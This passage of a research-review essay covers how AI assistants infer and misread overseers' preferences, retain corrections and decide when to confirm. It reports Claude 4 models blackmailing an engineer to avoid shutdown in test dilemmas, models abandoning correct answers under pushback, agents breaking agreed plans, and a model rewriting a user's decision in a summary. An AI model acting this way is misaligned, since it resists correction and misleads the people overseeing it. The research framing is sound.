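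People can approve of descriptions of themselves that are of little use for predicting their choices. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) asked 64 employees of the music service Deezer to rate descriptions of their taste that language models had written from their listening histories (*Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*). Participants rated their own profiles above other people's, so they weren't approving every profile indiscriminately. But their ratings depended on which model had written the profile, not on whether it covered a month of listening or a year. The profiles they recognised themselves in were only slightly better for recommending music.

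The way people can respond may matter too. In the film experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues, confirming or removing inferences didn't help, but letting participants move each one along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love" made the system's predictions 2.6 percentage points more accurate.

### What people say matters and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people said they valued in AI answers with how they scored actual answers. It uses PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with AI models from late 2023. Before chatting, 1,396 participants rated from 0 to 100 how much various qualities of an answer mattered to them, including safety, factuality and creativity. In each conversation, up to four models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covered 29,347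 answers from 21 models.

The researchers measured features of each answer's text and estimated how these related to its score, compared with other answers to the same message.

| Feature of the answer | Change in score for one standard deviation more of it |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

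Participants had given safety an average importance of 80.5, but cautionary phrases made almost no difference to their scores. The phrases also had almost no relation to how safe participants thought an answer was. So although participants look rather like the overseer who claims to value caution, they may have wanted safe advice without believing that warnings made it safe.

The gap between what people said they valued and their ratings depended heavily on how the researchers measured each quality. When the researchers used features of the text, people rewarded a quality by an average of only 0.08 points more for each standard deviation of importance they gave it, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers used other participants' opinions of how well each model did on that quality, the difference was 0.93 points. Part of this reflected models that people thought were good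 at everything, but a difference of 0.29 remained after the researchers removed general quality. So someone who says they value creativity probably does favour models that others find creative, but this doesn't show what an AI should put in its next answer.

Length raised an answer's rating less among participants who had often asked for shorter answers in other conversations, even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. A specific request like "Keep it short" therefore seems to predict someone's ratings better than a stated value like "I value concision", at least for length.

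Information about individual people did little to help predict which of two answers they would score higher. A model with no information about who was judging got 65.8% of pairs right, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu found no detectable improvement from any of four ways of adding people's stated priorities. Adding their specific comments gained 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 from a better model of people in general. A person's own past scores didn't reliably help either, probably because a median of six conversations per person is too few to work out someone's tastes. So an AI that doubts what its overseer says they want can't simply rely on a few of their past scores instead.

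### Urgent emails and tedious ones

People also seem to have been wrong about a more concrete matter in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026). The study used 16 scenarios about work emails, covering every combination of urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, from a more or less important sender, and routine or unusual. Fifty people who regularly handle email at work each saw 15 pairs and chose which email in each pair they would rather have an AI draft. They then ranked the four factors by importance.

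The researchers used the 750 choices to give each scenario a Bradley–Terry score. Effort had a correlation of 0.597 with these scores and urgency had a correlation of about zero, yet participants ranked urgency first. The paper overstates this result by calling it a "complete preference inversion". Participants ranked effort almost as high as urgency, with average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06, so their main mistake was that they overrated urgency.

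They may have been partly right about that too. Participants seemed to want help with urgent emails when they were routine but not when they were unusual, although this interaction was not statistically significant. If urgency makes people want more help with routine emails and less with unusual ones, its average effect could be zero even for someone who always considers it.

Lai and colleagues then tested three simple rules for predicting the choices. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 55.2% of the time.

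| Basis of the rule | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type of email | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| What participants said | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| What participants chose | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The rule based on people's words did slightly worse than weighting every factor equally. The rule based on their choices beat it by 3.6 percentage points, a small but statistically significant difference. The choice-based rule had an advantage because its weights came from the same choices it was tested on, but a machine-learning model still reached 60.5% on choices outside its training data.

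Participants mentioned urgency in 20.3% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections afterwards. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that a deadline sounds like a more professional reason for wanting help than avoiding effort. If so, participants might well reject an accurate statement from an AI, such as "You want help with emails that are tedious to write."

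People may know their own preferences better when asked about a particular case. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that people predicted their own ratings of films they had not yet seen more accurately than recommender systems did. An overseer who misdescribes their general attitude to warnings might still know which of two answers about mould they would prefer.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

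So far, we have assumed that the overseer has a preference but describes it badly. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) argues that people often have no settled preference, especially about complex or unfamiliar things, and form one when someone asks. He illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing" till he calls them, just as a preference may not exist until someone asks about it.

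His main evidence comes from gambles, including some offered on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. On average, both are worth the same:

(11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9 chips

(2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9 chips

Players chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer one set a higher selling price on the other. Choosing seems to draw attention to the chance of winning, and naming a price to the size of the prize. An AI that learned from these players' choices would tell them that they preferred the safer bet, while one that learned from their prices would tell them the opposite, and both accounts would match the evidence. Economists eventually got rid of such reversals, but only in markets with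 repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Ratings of AI answers can be just as unsettled. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM participant who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and 54. The researchers think the greeting gave people nothing to have a preference about, whereas the answer about Kanye could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the participant had in mind. An AI that inferred a preference from the "Hello" scores and restated it would probably be describing a preference that never existed.

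A restatement can therefore change the preference it reports. In *User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems* (2025), a participant describes hearing a convincing explanation of why they had liked a song and thinking, "Ah, so this must be my taste." *You Know What You Will Like* cites earlier research in which showing people a predicted rating pulled their own rating towards it. Wu notes that in some choice-blindness experiments, even choices or attitudes that researchers had falsely attributed to people influenced what those people later chose and how they intended to vote. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing the wording of a question could also shift the preferences people expressed, though not equally in every setting.

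If the household assistant tells its overseer "You value careful answers," the overseer might agree and start rewarding warnings to be consistent. The ratings would then seem to confirm the assistant's claim, even if it was wrong at first. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if an AI is judged only by how well it satisfies the preferences people express, nobody can tell whether it respects their judgment or has shaped what they want. Growing agreement between an AI and its overseer could be a sign of either.

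### Does reflection improve preferences?

The opposing view is that a considered preference is better than a hasty one, even if an AI helped someone form it. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law tested a system that gets people to reflect on a value while it learns what they mean by it. In their first study, 21 participants watched an agent pick apples among orchards belonging to different agents and explained whether it was behaving respectfully. The language model GPT-3.5 then listed the features they appeared to be judging by and suggested others they might consider. Participants explained which of these mattered to them, and a third of them revised their earlier feedback. The model used the whole conversation to predict their verdicts on new cases. A second study, with nine people, did the same for dilemmas facing a self-driving car.

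| Source of the predictions | Respectful behaviour | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, with the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model, without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own verdicts | 59% | 79% |
| The same kind of network trained on everyone's verdicts | 48% | 77% |

Reflection helped in both studies, although the evidence from the nine people is borderline. The reflective system, with only four examples from each person, also did better than a network trained on 30 verdicts about respect, a word that participants understood in very different ways. Participants agreed more about the car dilemmas, where the ordinary networks did better.

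These results show that the dialogue made people's verdicts easier to predict, not that it improved their preferences. Participants gave their verdicts straight after the conversation, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. The system may have helped them work out what they already thought, or it may have supplied the standards they then used to judge. It is also unclear how long the changes lasted. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that preferences that had shifted while people were making a decision returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Blair, Larson and Law's participants took about 14 minutes on average to give their verdicts, so asking them again a week later would have been a much stronger test.

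### When words and ratings conflict

An AI that notices a conflict between what its overseer says and what they reward has three options.

| Policy | What the assistant does about warnings | What this assumes about authority |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the words | Keeps them | Overseers decide what they want by saying so, and ratings that disagree are lapses |
| Follow the ratings | Drops them | What people reward shows what they want, and they have no special authority to describe it |
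| Show the conflict | Describes the ratings and asks what to do | Overseers have the final say, but may not know how they have been rating |

When a system follows what people say they want, they can ask for something different from what they have done so far. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) describes this as an advantage of written profiles, which let people state aspirations. One of Deezer's participants was sad that the profiles left out Carioca funk and Afrobeat, which they loved but seldom played because they didn't know how to find good tracks. A system that followed only their listening would never have helped. But an email assistant that followed people's words would interrupt them over every urgent message.

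Lai and colleagues favour learning from people's behaviour over having them fill in a settings page. This avoids relying on flattering self-descriptions, but it treats every reward as an endorsement. Someone may mark down a warning because it is irritating and still be glad, on reflection, that it was there. The policy also needs far more ratings than most overseers give, and those ratings may depend on how the AI asked for them.

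Showing the conflict is usually the best of the three when the stakes justify an interruption, because it gives the overseer information they may lack without deciding for them. Lai and colleagues also recommend showing people what their choices reveal, though they haven't tested how people respond. The danger is that the overseer may adopt the AI's account as their new opinion. Slovic describes a similar problem in medicine, raised by the philosopher Douglas MacLean. A doctor who explains the options to a patient also helps to construct the patient's preference, and must do so without dominating. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) adds that people care about how their preferences change. They generally welcome changes they bring about themselves by learning something, but not changes that somebody else engineers, even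 openly.

The assistant should tell the overseer what they said and how they rated the answers before it interprets either. It could say, "You've told me caution matters to you, but you marked down all six answers that had a warning. Should I keep the warnings, shorten them, move them or drop them?" This is better than "You don't really like warnings", which might offend the overseer or persuade them that it must be true. The assistant could also show two answers that are identical except that one includes a warning, since an overseer who sounds cautious in general may be more candid about a particular draft.

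Whichever policy the assistant follows, overseers have authority over their own preferences but not over other people's safety, such as the safety of a reader who is about to mix bleach with ammonia.

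## Does a correction change what the AI learned?

Suppose the household-advice assistant says, "From now on I'll leave out the warnings." The overseer replies, "No, keep the warnings but put them last." The assistant apologises and agrees, but the wrong lesson may still be in place. What has to change depends on where the assistant stores that lesson.

| Where the lesson is | What has to change | How it can stay the same |
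|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Which instruction the assistant follows in later replies | "I'll leave out the warnings" is still in the text and still affects the replies |
| A saved note | The line "user doesn't want warnings" | The assistant never edits the file, or adds a new line and keeps the old one |
| A reward model | The scores, so that draft A beats draft C | Nobody turns the correction into comparisons |
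| The trained weights | The answers in new conversations | Nobody trains the assistant on the correction |

The assistant can write the same apology in all four cases.

Editing one line can put a saved note right, but one remark does very little to a reward model. Suppose its training data include 1,000 comparisons between answers that differ only in whether they contain a warning, and the answer without one won 800 times. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry lead for leaving the warning out is

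ln(800/200) ≈ 1.386

If the overseer's correction adds one comparison that the warning wins, the lead becomes

ln(800/201) ≈ 1.381

Removing the lead would take 600 such comparisons. A developer could instead delete the misleading comparisons or give the correction extra weight, much as the robot that asked about the laptop learned about it mainly from the new demonstrations. Even then, the assistant's behavior won't change until it trains on the new scores.

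### The rejected lesson stays in the text

A correction in the conversation may not work, because the model's context window still contains the lesson the overseer rejected as well as the correction.

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks in maths, coding, database queries and software tool use. In one task, a user wants the price of four bags, suggests two instead, and then either confirms the change or drops it. If the user drops it, the answer should still be $300, the price of four bags.

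| How the model received the task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7% |
| Spread over several messages | 55.4% |
| Spread out, with two extra clarifications | 51.0% |
| Spread out, with a change proposed and accepted | 49.9% |
| Spread out, with a change proposed and rejected | 47.4% |

Most of the loss came from spreading the task out, but a rejected proposal lowered accuracy by another eight percentage points, even though it left the task unchanged. The rejected content appeared in 60% of new errors after a rejection, and the old requirement appeared in 31% of new errors after an accepted change. Repetition made this worse. In the four models shown, four rejected proposals lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 for four rounds of clarification. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 stayed at 85% or above on every version of the coding tasks, so models can learn to handle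 such changes, though neither did nearly as well with databases or tools.

In saying "no", the overseer rejects one rule and supplies another, so the assistant could make either kind of error. It might drop the warnings after all, or keep them at the top.

Telling a model to ignore its earlier answers may not help. In tests with questions about videos, *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) found that this instruction slightly lowered one model's accuracy, from 58.0% to 54.7%. Deleting those answers or hiding them from the model worked about as well as having a user point out the wrong ones. An overseer can do something similar by opening a new conversation and stating the corrected instruction once.

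Developers can also train for this. Chen and colleagues gave one copy of a model a clean statement of the final task and trained a second copy, which saw the whole conversation, to match the first copy's answers. Average accuracy across four models rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. After rejected proposals, however, this method did no better than ordinary training on the same tasks.

### Apologies and agreements

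An apology is even weaker evidence of learning than a changed answer, because models sometimes apologise when they were right. In an example from *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), the model Qwen3-8B correctly names Novak Djokovic as the winner of the 2021 Australian Open. A simulated user then angrily insists it was Alexander Zverev. The model replies "I made a mistake" and gives a score for a final Zverev never won.

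A more thorough admission may not undo the problem either. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examined how a conversation about chakras shifted a model's internal activity. The researchers then added an exchange in which the model reviewed its replies and criticised them for reinforcing misleading ideas, but this only partly reversed the shift.

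An apology also doesn't show that a model will behave differently in the next conversation. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) reports on four models that seldom refused prompts inviting harmful answers. The researchers corrected the models 6,377 times, and each time the models acknowledged the harm and accepted the criticism. In new sessions on the same day and a week later, the models again answered at least 99% of the prompts. The researchers partly inferred these later figures from the sessions' lack of memory, which is also why the corrections didn't last.

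AI agents that agree on a plan may not carry it out even minutes later. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents share supplies such as wood and stone in 720 games of four rounds each. In each round, the agents exchanged up to five messages each and then independently submitted their purchases. If together they asked for more than was available, both got nothing. A language model that judged the transcripts found broken agreements in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of the rounds where the agents asked for too much. Sometimes an agent proposed a split and then worked out its purchases without referring to that proposal.

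Letting both agents see each other's projects reduced broken agreements only from 14.8% to 13.8% in the pairing the researchers tested, so missing information wasn't the main cause. Some agents may have broken agreements because they benefited from it, and the judging model's labels matched people's only moderately well. But the agents did respond to obvious failure. In games where the projects stayed the same, they repeated their purchases in only 0.6% of rounds after asking for too much, compared with 55.1% after other rounds. An assistant that agrees to keep the warnings and then drops them gets no such signal unless somebody checks its answers.

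### Stubborn models and pliable ones

Models differ greatly in whether they change their answer when a user objects. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested five models on 2,511 maths problems that had an answer and 2,600 that didn't. One of the problems without an answer was how many crayons there are in 16 rows of −6 crayons each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered −96, where a person would probably have questioned the problem.

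The models seldom started a repair themselves. They responded appropriately to 18% (DeepSeek) to 45% (Phi-4) of the impossible problems. When they answered one wrongly, they still mentioned that something was odd 42% (Phi-4) to 70% (Claude) of the time.

The researchers then challenged every answer in three separate ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked the same question but named the answer, or asked "Shouldn't it be 36?", though 36 wasn't the answer to any of the problems. The table covers the problems that had an answer, and the ranges show how results varied across the three challenges.

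| Model | Right answers it kept | Wrong answers it corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| Mistral-7B | 63–92% | Up to 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 57–69% | 62–70% |

The right-hand column is based on few cases for the best models, since Claude got only about 50 of these problems wrong. All five models are also older than today's leading ones. Still, the contrast between models is large. GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept nearly all their answers, including most of their mistakes, while DeepSeek corrected most of its mistakes but also abandoned a large share of its right answers.

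An overseer's "no" may have no effect on a stubborn model, but it affects a pliable one whether or not anything was wrong. DeepSeek was right 95% of the time at first and abandoned 43% of its right answers when asked "Are you sure?" Out of every 100 answers, it therefore abandoned about 41 right ones and at most 5 wrong ones, so at least 89% of the answers it abandoned were right. An overseer who took a changed answer as a sign that the objection was sound would usually be mistaken.

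The overseer is the authority on what they meant, so an assistant has reason to accept their corrections. But one that yields too easily would accept a slip as readily as a considered correction. It might also give up the preference "put the warnings last" the next time somebody complains, much as the judging models switched under pressure.

Proposing a specific replacement can make a correction less effective. When users challenged Claude's wrong answers to impossible problems without suggesting another answer, it moved to an appropriate response between 34% and 46% of the time, but only 13% of the time when the user proposed 36 as the answer. "Keep the warnings but put them last" also proposes a replacement, which makes it more useful than a bare "no" if the overseer has worded it correctly.

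### When the mistake becomes part of the record

When a reply reveals a misunderstanding, the original speaker can correct it in the next turn, which is called third-position repair. This is harder when the reply presents the misunderstanding as something both sides have already agreed on.

*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes an exchange from a long and frustrating coding session. The user said that they would return to a software framework in some better future and unify the code with it, but needed to escape a loop of problems today. The model replied, "Got it. That's the right call today," and offered a plan that ruled out several things, including "later we'll unify". It had turned a commitment the user had postponed into something forbidden, in the middle of a list that began with agreement.

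The user could still object, but would have to notice the phrase and reopen a question the model had treated as settled. If the user doesn't object, later replies build on the altered version. Bensen warns that people often deal with a long, muddled session by asking for a summary and starting again. If the summary contains the altered version, the new session starts with the mistake, and the user's original words remain in the old transcript.

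The household assistant could lose a correction this way. After agreeing to put the warnings last, it might write, "As we agreed, the warnings are now out of the way." A summary might then say "user wants warnings out of the way", and the assistant would drop the warnings in the next session. An overseer who read that summary would find something close to their own instruction.

Other models did badly at finding the distortion in Bensen's example. In 40 sessions, Bensen asked models from ten families to assess the exchange. At first, the models reported a problem in 16 sessions but did not identify the reversal in any. After further questions, they found the relevant passages without direct pointers in 11 sessions and with them in 21. In the other eight, they never fully located the problem. Bensen took the exchange from personal work, scored the answers alone, and revised the questions along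 the way. The result shows that this distortion is hard to notice, but not how common such distortions are.

A record can also be wrong about who decided something. In another of Bensen's sessions, the user asked whether "we" were sneaking a different section into the methodology of a document they were writing together. The model answered, "you've been sneaking theoretical content into a methods section." A saved note that said "user decided to drop the warnings" would make the same mistake if the assistant had only inferred that rule, and it would discourage anyone from questioning it. A safer note would quote the overseer's words and attribute any interpretation to the assistant.

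### Too narrow or too wide

Even an accurate record of "keep the warnings but put them last" doesn't specify where the rule applies. The assistant might follow it only for questions about mould, or it might also follow it for questions about the gas boiler, where the warning has to come first.

In 2024, Stephan and colleagues measured how far conversational feedback spread in the small model Mistral-7B. They used 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in certain situations, such as answering specific Python coding questions with code alone. They tested each piece on relevant prompts, unrelated prompts, and near misses, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for natural language processing. The table shows how much the feedback changed the model's answers, where 1 is the largest possible change.

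| Method | Change where the feedback applied | Change where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Preference training on relevant cases only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Training on relevant cases, near misses and unrelated cases | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The last method, which Stephan and colleagues call C3PO, uses GPT-4 to write prompts where the feedback applies and counterexamples, which are similar prompts where it doesn't. It trains the model to revise its answers to the relevant prompts and keep its old answers to everything else. Reasoning about relevance made the model more cautious everywhere, while the counterexamples mostly limited the feedback's spread to other prompts. An overseer who says "put the warnings last, but not for the boiler" gives one such counterexample.

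Two years later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite problem, a lesson that didn't spread far enough. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well, but its rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used similar cases but had the assistant explain its values and reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

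They then tried examples less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the model did better on a separate, broader audit. The researchers concluded that teaching principles can work better than showing good behaviour alone, and that doing both seems to work best.

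The larger set of test-like cases apparently contained reasoning too, so the change of setting, and not only the reasons, probably helped the lesson carry over. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, the rate of bad behaviour went back up to 19%. They say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

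Another drawback of training directly on test-like cases is that the model then passes the test even if the wider problem remains. If a developer corrected the household assistant with a hundred questions about bleach, they would learn little about its other answers by testing it on bleach.

The success of *Teaching Claude Why* left open how widely such training generalizes. Writing on behalf of an Anthropic research team in December 2026, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, since a method can carry over to several difficult tests and still fail elsewhere.

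These experiments concerned broad ethical conduct and used millions of tokens, so they are only suggestive evidence about a one-line correction. But giving a reason takes little effort. If an overseer says, "Put the warnings last, because people want the instructions, but make sure they see any danger in time," the assistant at least has grounds for treating the boiler differently.

### Checking the correction

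After a correction, the assistant should restate the lesson and say where it applies, for example, "In household advice, I'll put warnings after the instructions, unless the reader needs one before starting." If the overseer agrees, they can test the assistant with one question where the lesson applies and one where it doesn't.

The inside case should be about something other than mould, and the outside case should fall only just outside the correction. An unrelated prompt, such as the question about the Haitian revolution that Stephan and colleagues used, would reveal very little about warnings.

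| Removing limescale from a shower head | Relighting a gas boiler | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Warning after the instructions | Warning before the first step | The correction worked in both cases |
| Warning after the instructions | Warning after the instructions | It applies too widely |
| No warning | Warning before the first step | It applies too narrowly |
| No warning | No warning | The old lesson is still in force |

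The overseer should ask both questions in a new conversation, since in the old one the assistant can reread the correction. To test trained weights, they also have to turn off saved notes, because with a good note the assistant can answer correctly even if training changed nothing. For a reward model, a developer can score three versions of each answer: one with the warning first, one with it last and one without it.

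Two questions can easily miss an error, so the overseer should try more where a missing or late warning could injure someone.

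## When should an AI stop to confirm?

An assistant that stopped to confirm every lesson and test every correction would be exhausting to use, while one that never asked might send people cleaning instructions with no warning about bleach. People in conversation settle for understanding each other well enough for the purpose at hand, which is the grounding criterion. An AI needs a version it can calculate. Confirming an inferred preference is worth the interruption when

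p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the AI misread the feedback, d is the chance that confirmation catches and fixes the misreading, L is the loss this avoids, and c is the cost of asking. The rule is a close relative of Traum's formula, with L as the importance of the information and p × d as the improvement from checking it.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the household-advice assistant misread its three thumbs-downs, and that a misreading would do 50 units of harm on some arbitrary scale, while asking a question would do 2. If the overseer would catch 60% of misreadings, as air traffic controllers did with wrong read-backs, asking would prevent an average of 0.2 × 0.6 × 50 = 6 units of harm, three times the harm it does. If the overseer would catch only 9%, like Wu's annotators, asking would prevent just 0.9 units, less than the harm it does. Asking is worthwhile here only if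 d, the chance that the overseer catches a misreading, is above 20%.

The second result only compares asking this particular question with not asking it, so it doesn't settle whether the assistant should apply the lesson at all. The expected loss from a misreading is 10 before the question and 9.1 after it. Suppose that, compared with leaving the assistant's behaviour alone, applying the right lesson is worth 8 and applying the wrong one does 42 of harm, a difference of 50.

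| What the assistant does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Leaves its behaviour alone | 0 |
| Applies the lesson without asking | 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 42 = −2 |
| Asks a question that catches 9% of misreadings, then applies the lesson | −2 + 0.9 − 2 = −3.1 |
| Asks a question that catches 60%, then applies the lesson | −2 + 6 − 2 = +2 |

If only the weak question is available, the assistant should leave its behaviour unchanged and look for a better check, such as having the overseer choose between drafts. A check that caught 60% of errors would be better than acting unchecked, even after subtracting 5 for making the check, but leaving the behaviour unchanged would still be slightly better. Acting unchecked is sometimes right. If the correct lesson were worth 20 and the wrong one did 30 of harm, L would still be 50, but applying the lesson without asking would have an expected value of +10.

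The rule depends on a good estimate of p, the chance that the AI has misread the feedback. An AI that judged "leave out warnings" by how well it fits the feedback might put p at 2%. Asking would then seem to be worth only 0.6, too little to justify the question. The AI can estimate p more safely from how often similar inferences were wrong in the past than from its confidence in this one.

### What can be undone

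L is smaller when somebody can reverse the action before it does harm. If the assistant shows the overseer a draft without warnings, a misreading leads only to one irritated reply, because the overseer can catch the mistake by reading the draft. If the assistant sends the draft to a reader who already has an ammonia cleaner in the bucket, nobody can take it back.

A change that is easy to undo can still cause a large loss if nobody notices it. Deleting a line from a saved note takes a second, but if the line makes each answer worse by 1 and stays in the note for 50 answers, L is 50. The assistant can reduce that loss by mentioning a new lesson the first few times it uses it.

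### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Designers of telephone information systems faced the same choice in the 1990s because speech recognition often got words wrong. *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of a caller who tells a Dutch train timetable system, "I want to go to Swalmen." The system can confirm this explicitly by asking "Do you want to go to Swalmen?" It can also confirm it implicitly by asking "When do you want to travel to Swalmen?", which shows the caller what the system recognized while moving on to the next question.

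Explicit and implicit confirmation differ most in how the system treats silence. *Miscommunication and error handling*, a thesis chapter on spoken dialogue systems, explains that a system that confirms explicitly usually waits for a "yes", while one that confirms implicitly assumes it is right unless the caller objects. The household assistant could ask, "Shall I leave out safety warnings from now on?" Or it could write, "Here's how to remove the mould, without the safety warnings this time," and take the lack of a complaint as approval.

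Explicit confirmation takes an extra turn, which callers may find annoying. Implicit confirmation is quicker when the system is right but awkward when it is wrong, because the caller has to dispute what the question assumes instead of answering it. Krahmer and colleagues studied 120 calls by 20 people. Replies to a wrong implicit confirmation averaged 7.1 words, and only 15% of them contained the word "no". Replies to a wrong explicit confirmation averaged 3.4 words. The researchers suggested confirming implicitly while a call goes well, and switching to explicit confirmation when long replies or corrections suggest trouble.

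They left out cases where callers accepted a wrong result, so their figures show how people object but not how often. Skantze (2007) measured how often in *Making grounding decisions*. Sixteen people described their surroundings to a system that was guiding them through a virtual city, and they failed to correct 82% of its wrong implicit confirmations. This was partly because the system spoke in fragments such as "a red building", with little of the intonation that would have shown their purpose, and people often didn't recognise them as checks. When the system checked explicitly and was right, people still failed to confirm 33% of the time.

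At that rate, d is 0.18 for an implicit confirmation, which would be worth 0.2 × 0.18 × 50 = 1.8 in the household example. That may justify adding a few words to a reply, but about four in five misreadings would remain.

### How earlier systems chose

The simplest systems chose by confidence alone. They accepted the recognized words when confidence was high, confirmed implicitly when it was fairly high and explicitly when it was fairly low, and asked the caller to repeat when it was lower still. Designers often set the thresholds by intuition. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a design guide for voice applications, recommends implicit confirmation when confidence is high and an error would matter little, and explicit confirmation when confidence is low or the system is about to do something it can't undo.

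Skantze worked out the costs from recorded conversations, measuring them in syllables because the total number spoken was the best predictor of how satisfied users were. For each option, he added up the syllables it would take if the system had heard correctly and if it hadn't, weighted by the chance of each. The cost of simply accepting, for example, is

(1 − q) × M

where q is the chance that the system heard correctly and M is the number of extra syllables that a misunderstanding would add. The table applies his formulas and estimates to three remarks.

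| What the system heard | M | Cheapest option if 70% sure | Cheapest option if 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can see a two storey building" | 11 | Discard it | Accept it |
| "I can see a mailbox" | 76 | Confirm explicitly | Accept it |
| "I want to go to an ATM" | 262 | Confirm explicitly | Confirm explicitly |

Many buildings have two storeys, so mentioning this does little to locate the user, and the system loses little by ignoring it. Mentioning a mailbox narrows down the location a lot. If the system mishears the destination, it guides the user to the wrong place, so by these estimates it should ask unless it is more than about 96% sure it heard correctly.

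Skantze hadn't tried the calculated thresholds in a working system, and he warned that using them would change the estimates they were based on. The rule for confirming preferences has the same problem, because an AI that starts asking more often will change how carefully people answer.

Spoken dialogue systems have an advantage over an AI that learns from feedback, because a speech recogniser produces a confidence score that designers can compare with what the caller actually said. *Miscommunication and error handling* describes a system that improved its confidence estimates by learning from callers' answers to its clarification requests, and did nearly as well as one that learned from human labels. An AI could estimate how often it misreads people in the same way, but every careless "yes" would push that estimate too low.

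### How often language models check

Early chat models checked understanding much less often than people. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 300 conversations in which a person taught English, gave emotional support or asked for a donation to charity. For each of that person's messages, they had GPT-3.5 write an alternative from the same preceding text. The model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the people's to ask a clarifying question, ask a follow-up question or only acknowledge what the other person had said.

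The researchers suspected that training on human preferences was part of the cause. They trained a small model, Mistral-7B, first on examples of good answers and then on preferred and rejected answers, and tracked how well it agreed with people about when to check. Agreement showed no trend in the first stage and fell steadily in the second. In the preference data, 13.77% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. Those preferences came from an AI, but other models trained on human preferences also checked less often afterwards. A rater who sees a single reply may well prefer an answer over a question, even when the question would have led to a better answer later.

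Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more follow-up questions in the emotional support conversations raised the share of its messages containing one from 11% to 42%, well above the human supporters' 28%. But it still often asked them at different points than the humans did.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares logs from Bing Chat and WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, a third as often as the users did. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked in only 2% of turns, so the models' rate wasn't low in itself. But users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the models and in 3% with the human assistants, though the tasks weren't the same. Problems also tended to persist in WildChat,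 where the chance that a user's message signalled one was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% right after another such message.

The researchers used these logs to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests. Some are clear, while others, such as "I need to remove a heart", can't be answered properly without more information. To score, a model must ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or simply answer, depending on the request. The models tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. They almost always just answered, so they got 96% of the clear requests right and 2% of the rest.

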